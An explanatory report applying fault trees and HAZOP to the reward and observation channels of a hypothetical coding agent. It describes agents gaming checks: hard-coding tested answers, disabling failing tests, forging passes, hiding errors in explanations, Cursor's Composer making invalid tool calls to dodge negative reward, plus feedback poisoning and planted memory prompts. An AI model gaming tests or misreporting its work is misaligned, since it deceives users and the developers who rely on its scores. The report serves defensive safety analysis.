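# Systematic hazard analysis of reward and observation channels in deployed AI agents

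## What hazard analysis is and how feedback reaches an AI agent

Hazard analysis is a search for the ways a system could do harm, made early enough that engineers can still change the system. Engineers have used formal methods for it since the 1940s, at first on military equipment, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes it as an essential step in building nuclear power plants and passenger planes. The best-known methods include fault trees, which work back from one unwanted event to its causes; HAZOP, in which a team applies guide words such as "no" and "late" to each part of a design; and STPA, which looks for unsafe commands and faulty feedback in a model of who controls what.

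An AI agent is a program that takes actions to carry out a task. It acts on information from files, web pages and tools, and its developers shape its behaviour with scores from tests and human ratings. The agent, an outsider or a fault can distort the information or the scores. The question is whether methods from aerospace, rail and the process industries can find where this could happen before it does harm.

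### Loss, hazard, cause and safeguard

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A gauge sent the tank's level to a screen in the control room. At 3:05 the next morning the reading went flat, although the tank was still filling. The supervisor relied on three alarms, but none of them sounded because they took their level from the same gauge. A separate high-level switch, which should have shut the incoming valves and sounded a last alarm, also failed to respond. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and just after six the vapour exploded. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes after the criminal trials, records more than 40 people injured, no deaths and a fire that lasted five days.

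The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as damage to anything that people with a stake in the system value. At Buncefield, the losses were the injuries, the burnt tanks and the polluted groundwater. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, and at Buncefield it was a tank taking in more petrol than it could hold. The air was still that night, and the vapour spread into a cloud some 360 metres wide. A strong wind might have scattered it, but the overfilling would still have been a hazard because the definition assumes worst-case conditions.

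Causes explain how the system got into that state. In this case, the gauge stuck, and the switch did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was meant to stop tampering. Safeguards are meant to keep a cause from becoming a hazard, or a hazard from becoming a loss. Here they were the alarms, the switch, and the wall around the tank, although the wall leaked.

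Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave components out of the list of hazards, because naming a cause too early makes other causes easy to overlook. An analyst who starts from "the tank overfills" has to consider the switch as well as the gauge, and might also consider the padlock, whereas one who starts from "the gauge sticks" will probably only improve the gauge.

People at the depot already knew about many of the individual problems. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its top position and letting it settle, but the failures were not recorded in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch. The site relied on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. Nobody had done a risk assessment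 of the control room. A fixed procedure is useful because people relying on experience look at the parts that already worry them. When they follow a procedure, they ask the same question about every part and leave a written record for someone else to check.

Every hazard analysis technique contains some idea of how accidents happen, as *STPA Primer* points out, and it will tend to miss accidents that the idea leaves out. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that older tools, including HAZOP and fault trees, look for components that fail or conditions that drift, while software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended. She helped create STPA, so she is not a neutral judge, but the handbook's example of the Mars Polar Lander is hard to dismiss. The lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false signals,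 as engineers could expect, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no part had broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, extend the point to AI systems, which can operate exactly as their training shaped them and still bring about a hazard.

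### Agents, rewards and training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent receives observations, chooses actions and earns a reward, which is a number that scores how it did. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In an agent built around a language model, the policy is largely determined by the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the weights to make behaviour that scored well more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug nearer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The training procedure uses only this reward and has no separate measure of whether the kitchen is tidy.

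*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task people have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A reward process connects the task to the observed reward. It usually consists of a program that computes the score and some means of collecting the data the program needs, and it may also let users update the scoring.

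An AI agent can keep training after it is deployed. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, checks the result for regressions and releases it. Training on live use is spreading. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train its models on what individual users of its Copilot assistant type and receive, unless they opt out. Business and enterprise accounts are exempt.

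### The example agent

A single hypothetical coding agent will serve for every method. It takes tickets, which are written requests to fix or add something in a piece of software. For each ticket it edits the repository (the collection of code, tests and settings that makes up the software), runs the tests and explains its change to a user. While it works it reads test output, repository files, web pages and notes that it saved earlier. Its developers later retrain it on the record of this work. A ticket earns 1 point if the tests pass on the repository as the agent left it, and 0.5 if the user approves:

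$$\hat r = T + 0.5\,U$$

$T$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, $U$ is 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise, and the hat marks an observed reward. The formula omits whether the ticket is really resolved, because nobody measures it. An agent can therefore earn 1.5 by hard-coding the one answer the tests check for and explaining it confidently, but at most 0.5 if it truthfully reports a faulty test and leaves it failing.

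A reward channel is everything between what the agent did and the score that trains or selects it. An observation channel is everything through which the agent learns the state of its task. The example agent has two reward channels and four observation channels.

| Label | Channel | What passes through it | What it should show | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Test reward | Final repository, test runner, pass/fail log, 1 point | The change works | The agent; anyone who can edit the repository; whoever runs the test machines |
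| R2 | Approval reward | The change and its explanation, user's rating, log, 0.5 point | The user got what the ticket asked for | The agent, through its explanation; the user; whoever keeps the log |
| O1 | Test output | Text from the test runner during the work | Which tests pass now | As for R1 |
| O2 | Repository files | Code, comments, documentation, settings | The state of the software | The agent; other contributors; authors of imported packages |
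| O3 | Web pages | Documentation, forum answers, search results | Facts about tools and errors | Whoever writes the page |
| O4 | Saved notes | The agent's own notes from earlier work | What earlier work established | The agent; anyone whose text ends up in a note |

R1 and O1 depend on the same tests, so one edit can both mislead the agent and distort its training. Two hazards follow from the table: a change that does not resolve its ticket may earn a high reward, or the agent may work from false information about its task. The losses are broken software that reaches users and later versions of the agent that produce more of it. Rismani and colleagues observe that people agree on what makes an aeroplane unsafe but disagree about which outcomes of AI systems count as harm. This example avoids most of that dispute, because an unresolved ticket that everybody believes is resolved is a loss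 to the user on any view.

### Who or what corrupts a channel

Channel corruption is any change that makes a reward or an observation inaccurately reflect what it should measure. For example, the agent can corrupt the reward R1 by changing how the tests run. *FrogNano* (2026), an account of training a small coding agent, includes a category for this among its checks for cheating. The category covers commands or edits that alter which tests run or how they evaluate the code, for instance through the test runner's configuration. An accident can also corrupt R1, as when a test runner crashes and logs a pass.

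An outsider needs little access to corrupt a model's training feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like any ordinary user, can only type prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one when it comes up. A few hundred such votes, mixed into ordinary feedback, made the trained model assert the falsehood in quite different contexts. The same method also pushed it towards insecure code. The training experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and simulated user logs, so they don't show how well a large company's filters would catch the attack. Still, a channel like R2 is exposed to this kind of attack.

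Observations can also be corrupted by accident, by the agent itself or by outsiders. The Buncefield gauge is an example of accidental corruption. The agent corrupts its own observations if it deletes a failing test and then reads the clean output in O1, or if it saves a guess in O4 and later reads the note as fact. Outsiders try to corrupt them too. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant entries in the saved memory of AI assistants. Many were behind buttons offering to summarise a page, and they told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. How many of these attempts succeeded varied with the assistant and over time, and some no longer worked on Microsoft's own product.

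### Tampering and misspecification

Reward tampering is corruption in which the agent changes the process that produces its reward, for example by rewriting the test configuration. The opportunity is common because standard coding benchmarks run their tests on the repository that the agent leaves behind. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, notes that a cheating agent controls that repository.

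Reward misspecification occurs when a reward process works as built but scores the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed that it would reflect finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues recount that the trained boat instead circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent above human players without completing the course. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, so it covers both tampering and misspecification, but the two need different repairs. Locking the test files would stop the tampering but would not fix the reward in CoastRunners.

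Some cases are hard to classify as either misspecification or tampering. Dharna and colleagues also describe a robot hand whose human judges saw it through a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object. The camera and the rating procedure worked as built, which suggests misspecification. But the robot had made the judges' view misleading, which fits what Everitt and colleagues class as tampering with the input to a reward function. Tampering seems the better label because the researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues for depth, which corrected the view without changing the scoring rule. An explanation that hides a failed test from the user would corrupt R2 in the same way.

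The word "corruption" has had a wider use. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, count the boat race as corruption along with broken sensors and hijacked channels. In their model each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

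$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

They then prove that if any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Regret is the true reward a policy forgoes compared with the best policy for that world. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption hides the reversal, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Any policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to a fixed total, so a policy that earns more in one earns less in the other. Identifying which channel is corrupt therefore takes outside knowledge, such as a set of states where the reward is known to be sound, and hazard analysis is one way of getting it.

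### What training adds to a faulty sensor

The gauge at Buncefield simply stuck, and no process there favoured gauges that read low. But training favours behaviour that makes R1 and R2 read well, whether or not the ticket is resolved. Each round of updates makes such behaviour more likely, even if nobody has bad intentions and the agent has nothing like a wish to cheat.

Cursor's engineers saw this effect in a live product. At first they discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. They describe these calls as deliberate, though selection alone would explain them. The engineers fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. At another point,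 Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it didn't write. Its editing rate fell until monitoring revealed the change.

Jackson and colleagues still see an advantage in live retraining, because people trying to get work done notice cheating that a simulated benchmark would give a higher score. This advantage holds only to the extent that the reward captures what users want, and the example agent's reward leaves out what they want most.

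An engineer can treat a sticking gauge as a chance event with some rate of failure. But a flaw in R1 that would affect one ticket in thousands by chance could affect most tickets once training has reinforced behaviour that exploits it. So the analyst has to ask how each channel could misreport and which behaviour would score better if it did. Engineers built fault trees, HAZOP and STPA for plants and vehicles, where usually only the first question arises. Researchers developed causal influence diagrams, graphs that mark an agent's decisions and the quantity it maximises, to work out what the agent would gain.

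## Fault trees for false rewards

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s for the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Ericson (1999), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, credits Watson and Mearns and dates the idea to about 1961. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in 1963, traces it to a September 1962 Bell study of the launch controls. The plan sets out how the missile's contractors should calculate the probability of an accidental launch, and its sample tree has three branches. In the first, a faulty command starts the launch sequence. In the second, random failures open the silo and ignite the first stage without a command. In the third, failures complete part of the sequence and a faulty command completes the rest.

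NASA was slower to rely on numerical risk estimates. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, and the agency largely gave up on such estimates until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), which NASA commissioned after it changed its mind, recounts this history.

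### How to build and calculate a tree

The analyst first defines the unwanted event, called the top event, precisely enough that anyone could tell whether it had happened, and then lists only its immediate causes. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to a more distant cause, such as the water company cutting off the supply, will overlook the pipe and the valves in between. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this rule "think small".

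Gates join causes to effects. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough to produce the effect, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. The analyst then breaks each cause down into its own causes, stopping at basic events, which need no further explanation or are the lowest level with usable data.

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a set that no longer causes the top event. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, gives the example of two pumps, either of which can fill a tank alone. Each pump can fail in four ways. The tank is underfilled only if both pumps fail, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 minimal cut sets, each with one failure from each pump.

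If the basic events are independent, the probability of a minimal cut set $M_i$ is the product of the probabilities of its events $b_{ij}$. If they are also rare, the probability of the top event is close to the sum over all the minimal cut sets:

$$P(\text{top}) \approx \sum_i P(M_i), \qquad P(M_i) = \prod_j P(b_{ij})$$

If each pump failure has a probability of 0.01, each pair has a probability of 0.0001, and the sixteen pairs add up to 0.0016. The sum is usually accurate enough when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1.

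### A tree for the example agent

For the example agent, the top event is "full reward is recorded for an unresolved ticket". This happens when the log shows all 1.5 points but the change doesn't do what the ticket asked. The tree's probabilities are conditional on the change being wrong, so they are per wrong change rather than per ticket.

Full reward requires both the test point and the approval, so an AND gate sits directly under the top event. Thinking small helps here. The immediate cause of a false test point is not that the agent cheats. Either the log shows a pass that the test runner never reported, or the runner reported a pass for a wrong change, and the second possibility leads back to the tests and their settings. Following both rewards back in this way gives an OR gate on each side, with causes such as these:

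| Label | Basic event | Reward it produces |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The tests don't exercise the part that is wrong | Test point |
| T2 | The agent edits the test configuration so that a failing test doesn't run | Test point |
| T3 | The test runner crashes and logs a pass | Test point |
| U1 | The user approves without looking closely | Approval |
| U2 | The agent's explanation hides the error | Approval |
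| U3 | The log shows an approval that the user never gave | Approval |

The top event occurs when any event from the test side combines with any event from the approval side, so there are nine minimal cut sets. Each contains two events, so the design seems to have a useful safeguard. If one check misses a wrong change, the other may still catch it.

Suppose that the tests accept a wrong change with probability 0.2 and the user approves one with probability 0.3. These figures are invented for the example. If the two checks fail independently, the probability that both do is

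$$0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$$

or about one wrong change in seventeen.

### One change that defeats both checks

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if a wrong change that passes the tests is no more likely than any other wrong change to get past the user, which is hard to believe. Suppose a ticket asks for a function that converts dates between formats. The agent hard-codes the right answers for the few dates that the tests check, then tells the user that every test passes. The user accepts the change because the tests passed.

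Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the stuck gauge behind the three silent alarms at Buncefield was another. In the agent's tree, the persuasive wrong change is a basic event, C, that belongs under both OR gates. Writing OR as addition and AND as multiplication, as fault-tree analysts do, gives

$$(C + T_1 + T_2 + T_3)(C + U_1 + U_2 + U_3) = C + \text{nine pairs}$$

C is now a minimal cut set by itself, so one failure is enough even though the tree appeared to require two. Boeing warned the Minuteman contractors about this in 1963. If branches under an AND gate share a cause and the analyst multiplies their probabilities anyway, the calculated probability is too low. Under an OR gate, the same oversight makes it too high, which is less dangerous. Boeing's remedy was to simplify the algebra before putting in any numbers.

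How much C matters depends on how common it is. Let $c$ be the share of wrong changes that are of this kind, keep the overall rates at 0.2 and 0.3, and treat the two checks as independent for all other wrong changes. The probability of full reward is then

$$P = c + \frac{(0.2 - c)(0.3 - c)}{1 - c}$$

With $c = 0$ this gives 0.06 again. With $c = 0.1$, $P$ doubles to about 0.12. If every wrong change that passes the tests also persuades the user, $c$ and $P$ are both 0.2, which is the most $P can be because full reward requires passing the tests. An auditor who looked only at the separate rates for the two checks would see 0.2 and 0.3 in all three cases.

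The gap grows when individual failures are rarer. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant components that each fail with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 1 in a billion. But if just 1 percent of failures have a cause that affects all three, the probability is 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. They add that common causes matter more as engineers add redundant parts. For the example agent, adding a third reviewer who approves 30 percent of wrong changes would appear to cut the estimate from 0.06 to 0.018. If that reviewer reads the same explanation and sees the same passing tests, the true figure could still be 0.2. Tests that the agent has never seen would probably help more, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

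Training may also raise $c$, because a wrong change that passes both checks receives more reward than one that passes only one. Training therefore favours this overlap, which the independence calculation leaves out.

### What learning does to a failure rate

Suppose that some way of earning full reward without resolving the ticket exists, and that the agent stumbles on it with probability 0.01 in any one episode, meaning one attempt at a ticket. Over 1,000 independent episodes, the probability that it finds the route at least once is

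$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

A route that a tester would probably miss in ten trials is therefore almost certain to turn up in training. This assumes that the agent has an independent 1 percent chance of finding the route in each episode. If the figure is instead an analyst's estimate of the chance that the test runner has a certain flaw at all, running more episodes doesn't make the flaw more likely to exist.

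Repeated search alone is no problem for a fault tree. The usual formula for a component with a constant failure rate $\lambda$ over a time $t$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

and with $\lambda = 0.01$ per episode and $t = 1{,}000$ episodes it gives 0.99995, nearly the same answer. The trouble starts when training acts on what the search has found. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that a constant rate assumes no wear and no remaining early defects, so that failures are purely random. This is often reasonable for a valve. A valve that stuck yesterday may stick again today, but not because sticking earned a reward.

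The rate at which the agent uses the route depends on the rewards recorded so far. Suppose the agent works through ten rounds of 100 tickets, uses the route on 1 percent of tickets in the first round, and doubles its odds of using it with each round of training. The rate reaches about 14 percent in the fifth round and 84 percent in the tenth. Over all 1,000 tickets, the agent would use the route about 304 times, compared with 10 times at a constant rate of 1 percent. Doubling is an assumption, and the real speed would depend on the size of the updates and on how much better the route scored than honest work. Developers who noticed the route and gave it a low score could make the rate fall instead, as Cursor's engineers did when they began to count Composer's invalid tool calls as failures.

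With enough data on how long parts last, engineers can replace the constant rate with a curve that allows for wear. Wear depends on age and use, and can be measured on similar parts. The agent's rate, however, depends on how often the top event has already happened, which makes the top event a cause of its own basic events. A fault tree can't contain a loop like that. When two systems send signals to each other, an analyst following the NASA handbook cuts the loop, so that the tree for one system includes the other's internal faults but not the faults that the first system caused. Cutting the loop in the agent's tree would remove training.

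One way around this is to redraw the tree and remeasure the probabilities for each version of the agent. The handbook allows something similar for space missions, where each phase may need its own top event. With a training cycle as short as Cursor's, this would mean new measurements about every five hours. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines HAZOP and fault trees with a way of estimating how often a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, will be wrong in the conditions where people will use it. The estimate is designed for models that have finished training, so a comparable figure for the example agent would no longer hold after the next update.

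Teikari goes further and argues that software shouldn't have failure probabilities at all, because a given program is either correct or incorrect. That is too strict for agents built on language models, which usually choose their actions partly at random. The same version can resolve a ticket on one attempt and fail on the next, and developers can count how often each happens. Teikari's advice to keep the tree's logic and drop the numbers is still sensible for an agent that is learning, because C is a single-event cut set whether its probability is 0.0001 or 0.9.

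Large fault trees can have more than a million cut sets, so fault-tree software often discards those with a probability below a cutoff such as $10^{-12}$. But for a learning agent, a rare cut set that yields a high reward may be the most important one in the tree, so it would be better to rank cut sets by the reward they would yield as well as by how often they occur now.

### Acts that nobody thought of

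Leveson's objection that fault trees look for broken components is common. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), which compared methods in a study with students, describes fault trees as treating safety as a component problem and STPA as treating it as a control problem. The agent's tree already contains a counterexample in T1, where the tests run exactly as written and nothing breaks.

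Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish failures from faults to cover such cases. Their example is a drawbridge that rises because its operator gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge worked as designed, so it has not failed, but its position is a fault and belongs in the tree. The objection is therefore wrong about what a fault tree can include.

It is more convincing as a description of what analysts usually put in. The same handbook says they generally leave out errors of commission, in which a person does something harmful rather than omitting something necessary. Nobody can list all such actions or easily estimate their probabilities. T2, in which the agent edits the test configuration, is one of them, so an analyst who followed the usual practice would leave out the clearest case of reward tampering in the tree.

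Nuclear security analysts used fault trees to study deliberate acts. Erdmann and Fullwood (1975), in *On the Use of Fault and Decision Tree Analyses*, applied them to sabotage at a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Varnado and Haarman (1980), in *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, report that analysts had by then used sabotage fault trees on about 30 American plants. The basic events were a saboteur's actions, and analysts used the trees to identify which parts of a plant needed guarding. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, brought a similar structure to computer security, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as leaves.

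Choosing places to guard suits the example agent well. The agent's developers must block every cause on the test side or every cause on the approval side to rule out the top event. Scoring each change with a fresh copy of the tests and their settings would block T2 and other edits to those files that nobody had anticipated. But the agent's code would still run on the test machine, where it might interfere with the runner. C is a cause on both sides, and no guard on the files would stop it, because the agent must be able to write code and explain it.

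A tree can therefore protect against an unforeseen act if the act has to pass through a place the analyst has already marked. It does not help with places or goals the analyst never considered. Stamatelatos and colleagues state that a tree covers only the faults its analyst judges realistic. In the CoastRunners boat race, a tree for "high score without finishing the course" might well have led an analyst to the targets in the lagoon, but only if the analyst had first suspected that such a score was possible.

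The same limit applied when researchers first used fault trees to study global disasters caused by AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) maps combinations of events through which an AI far more capable than people might cause such a disaster. Its structure comes from the existing literature, so it organises dangers that other writers had already described. The NASA handbook recommends combining fault trees with methods that work forward from a possible deviation to its consequences, because an analyst who starts from a known disaster may miss others.

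## HAZOP for reward and observation signals

A HAZOP team takes a working part of a design, asks how it could behave differently, and traces each difference to its causes and consequences. Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the method in the early 1960s. The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz* traces it to Ken Gee, a production manager, although Kletz often gets the credit because he wrote the first book about it. Gee took "critical examination", a technique ICI used to question management decisions, and applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months to examine the design. Courses in the method opened to outsiders in 1974, and the first, held shortly after the disaster at the Flixborough chemical plant, was fully booked.

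The current international standard for HAZOP is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), which replaced the 2001 edition. Its worked examples include an automatic train protection system and the procedure for sounding a horn in a train yard, so engineers already use HAZOP on signals and instructions as well as pipes.

### How a session runs

The team divides the design into nodes, such as a tank or a length of pipe. For each node, it records the design intent, which the consultancy Primatech defines as the behaviour the designers require or want. It also lists the node's parameters, such as flow and pressure, which the 2016 standard calls properties. The team then combines a guide word with a parameter to get a deviation. For example, "more" and "temperature" give a temperature that is too high, and "reverse" and "flow" give liquid running backwards.

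The team then works out the consequences of each deviation. If they include an accident, Teikari explains, the team lists the possible causes and existing safeguards, decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and recommends an action if they aren't.

At Buncefield, one node could have been the level signal from Tank 912, with the intent that the reading follows the petrol level. Applying "no" to changes in the reading gives a flat line while the tank fills, caused by a stuck gauge and resulting in an overflow. The team would list the three alarms as safeguards, but should then cross them out because they take their level from the same gauge. That leaves the high-level switch, so the action would be to check that it works. This row is much easier to write after the explosion than before it, but the team would at least have had to consider a reading that stops changing.

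A test result is a message, so it has no pressure or temperature for HAZOP's guide words to modify. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, worked out what the guide words mean for messages. HAZOP-UML applies them to diagrams that show who sends what to whom, drawn in UML, a standard notation for software designs. A message's contents, timing, sender and receiver can each deviate. "More" can mean that a value is too high or that a message arrives too often, and "reverse" can mean that the sender and receiver are swapped.

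The tables below apply seven guide words to the value, timing and source of two signals in the example agent. That gives 21 combinations per signal, but "early" and "late" make sense only for timing, which leaves 17. The tables have no safeguards column because the example agent has no safeguards on either signal. The last column shows whether a row describes corruption by the agent, corruption by an outsider or an ordinary fault.

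### The test result sent to the trainer

The trainer is the program that updates the agent's weights. The design intent is that after each ticket and before the next update, the test runner sends the trainer one result, which is 1 if every test passes on the final repository and 0 if not. The guide word "no" means the same thing here for timing as it does for value, so sixteen rows remain.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action | Exposes |
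|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: no | No result arrives | The runner crashes, or the agent's code hangs it | The ticket drops out of training, so failure costs nothing | Score a missing result as 0 | Agent, fault |
| Value: more | 1 arrives instead of 0 | The agent disables a failing test, or the runner crashes and logs a pass | A wrong change earns reward | Use a fresh copy of the tests and settings | Agent, fault |
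| Value: less | 0 arrives instead of 1 | A test fails at random | Good work loses reward | Repeat failed tests a fixed number of times | Fault |
| Value: reverse | Pass and fail change places | A program reads the runner's success code backwards | Training favours broken changes | Regularly send a known pass and a known fail | Fault |
| Value: other than | The trainer reads something that isn't a test result | The agent's code prints a line that looks like a pass | A wrong change earns reward | Keep results separate from printed text | Agent |
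| Timing: more | Several results arrive for one ticket | The agent reruns an unreliable test until it passes | A lucky pass counts | Accept one run, started by the trainer | Agent |
| Timing: less | Results arrive for too few tickets | Slow tests exceed a time limit | Hard tickets disappear from training | Count and review missing tickets | Fault |
| Timing: reverse | Two results arrive in the wrong order | One test machine overtakes another | Each ticket gets the other's score | Put a ticket number on each result | Fault |
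| Timing: other than | The result comes from an earlier run | The runner reuses a stored result | The score describes old code | Tie each result to a version of the repository | Fault |
| Timing: early | The tests run before the last edit | The agent keeps editing after the run | Untested code earns reward | Freeze the repository before testing | Agent |
| Timing: late | The result arrives after the update | The test machines have a long queue | The score trains a later version of the agent | Record which version did the work | Fault |
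| Source: no | The result has no recorded sender | The log format has no field for it | Nobody can spot a forged pass | Have the runner sign its results | Fault |
| Source: more | Two programs write results | The agent's code adds its own entry | A forged pass counts | Let only the runner write to the log | Agent |
| Source: less | Too few groups of tests report | One group fails to start, or the agent deletes it | A partial pass counts as full | Check the number of tests | Agent, fault |
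| Source: reverse | Information flows from the trainer to the agent | Someone leaves the expected answers where the agent can read them | The agent hard-codes the answers | Store the answers elsewhere | Agent, fault |
| Source: other than | Another program sends the result | The agent or an intruder replaces the runner | A forged pass counts | Run tests on a machine the agent can't alter | Agent, outsider |

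The first row describes the loophole that Cursor's engineers left when they discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The fault tree for the example agent would not lead an analyst to it, because the tree's top event was full reward for a wrong change, and here the agent gains by getting no score. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a case similar to the second row, in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning during an evaluation included a plan to cheat by skipping tests.

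A false pass is hard to catch with a simple check on the value, since 1 is a normal result. Teikari describes how engineers working on a Korean reactor protection system replaced single guide words with longer phrases, including one that fits this kind of error, "within range, but wrong". They asked 20 such questions about each of 19 software modules that could fail to trigger a shutdown.

Nine of the sixteen rows expose possible corruption by the agent, but a team relying on the guide words alone might not notice it. For example, "More" leads to a false pass, and a team used to chemical plants might write "runner crashes" as the cause and move on. HAZOP has no standard column for the behaviour that a deviation would reward, so the team would have to add one.

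### The notes the agent rereads

The agent should read notes that it wrote itself, that correctly record what earlier work established, and that are still true. A note can lack a date, so the guide word "no" has a separate meaning for timing here, and the table has seventeen rows.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action | Exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: no | A note is missing | The save failed | The agent guesses or repeats work | Report failed saves | Fault |
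| Value: more | The note claims more than the work showed | The agent saved a guess as a finding | Later work relies on the guess | Store evidence with the note | Agent |
| Value: less | The note omits a condition | The agent shortened it | The agent uses a fix where it doesn't work | Link to the full record | Agent |
| Value: reverse | The note contradicts the result | The agent recorded a failed test as a pass | The agent skips a needed repair | Compare notes with test logs | Agent |
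| Value: other than | The note contains an order instead of a fact | A web page told the agent to save it | The agent obeys an outsider on later tickets | Never treat notes as instructions | Outsider |
| Timing: no | The note has no date | The format lacks one | Old and new facts look alike | Add a date | Fault |
| Timing: more | The agent reads one note on every ticket | The search always ranks it first | One error affects many tickets | Review the most-used notes | Fault |
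| Timing: less | The agent never rereads a useful note | The search misses it | The agent repeats a known mistake | Test the search | Fault |
| Timing: reverse | An old note replaces a newer one | Two copies of the agent save out of order | A corrected error returns | Keep every version | Fault |
| Timing: other than | The note concerns another version of the software | The search ignores versions | The agent applies the wrong advice | Label notes by version | Fault |
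| Timing: early | The agent saves a result too soon | It writes "tests pass", then edits again | A false pass looks settled | Save results after the final run | Agent |
| Timing: late | The agent reads the note after the facts changed | Someone updated a package | The advice no longer works | Give notes an expiry date | Fault |
| Source: no | The note has no recorded origin | The format lacks a field for it | A guess looks like a test result | Record the origin | Fault |
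| Source: more | Other people's notes get mixed in | Several users share one store | Facts from one project mislead another | Separate the stores | Fault, outsider |
| Source: less | The note has fewer independent sources than it seems | Several pages copied one wrong answer | An error looks confirmed | Trace each page's source | Fault |
| Source: reverse | The note feeds the documents used to check it | The agent copied a guess into the documentation | The guess seems to confirm itself | Mark text the agent wrote | Agent |
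| Source: other than | Somebody else wrote the note | An intruder edited the file | False facts steer later work | Sign notes and check the signature | Outsider |

The prompts that Microsoft's researchers found behind "summarise" buttons belong in the row for notes that contain an order. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, lists corrupted memory as a single risk, whether the false information was planted or accidental. HAZOP also starts from the deviation, but then separates its causes. This matters because a signature would stop an intruder's note but not a guess that the agent saved itself.

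Errors in notes can also build up. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how a faulty tool can distort an agent's feedback, and how the bad outcome then becomes "evidence" for later learning. The documentation row is a small example of this. Each row covers only one pass through the loop, so the team has to follow the consequence into the next ticket.

### Attackers, sensors and trained models

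Guiochet's method has been tested on a walking aid for elderly patients and two mobile factory robots. For the walking aid, it identified every hazard that an earlier workshop had listed and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff. One of the factory studies didn't use the guide words for sender and receiver because it involved only one robot and one person. Those guide words matter much more for the example agent, which reads text from strangers.

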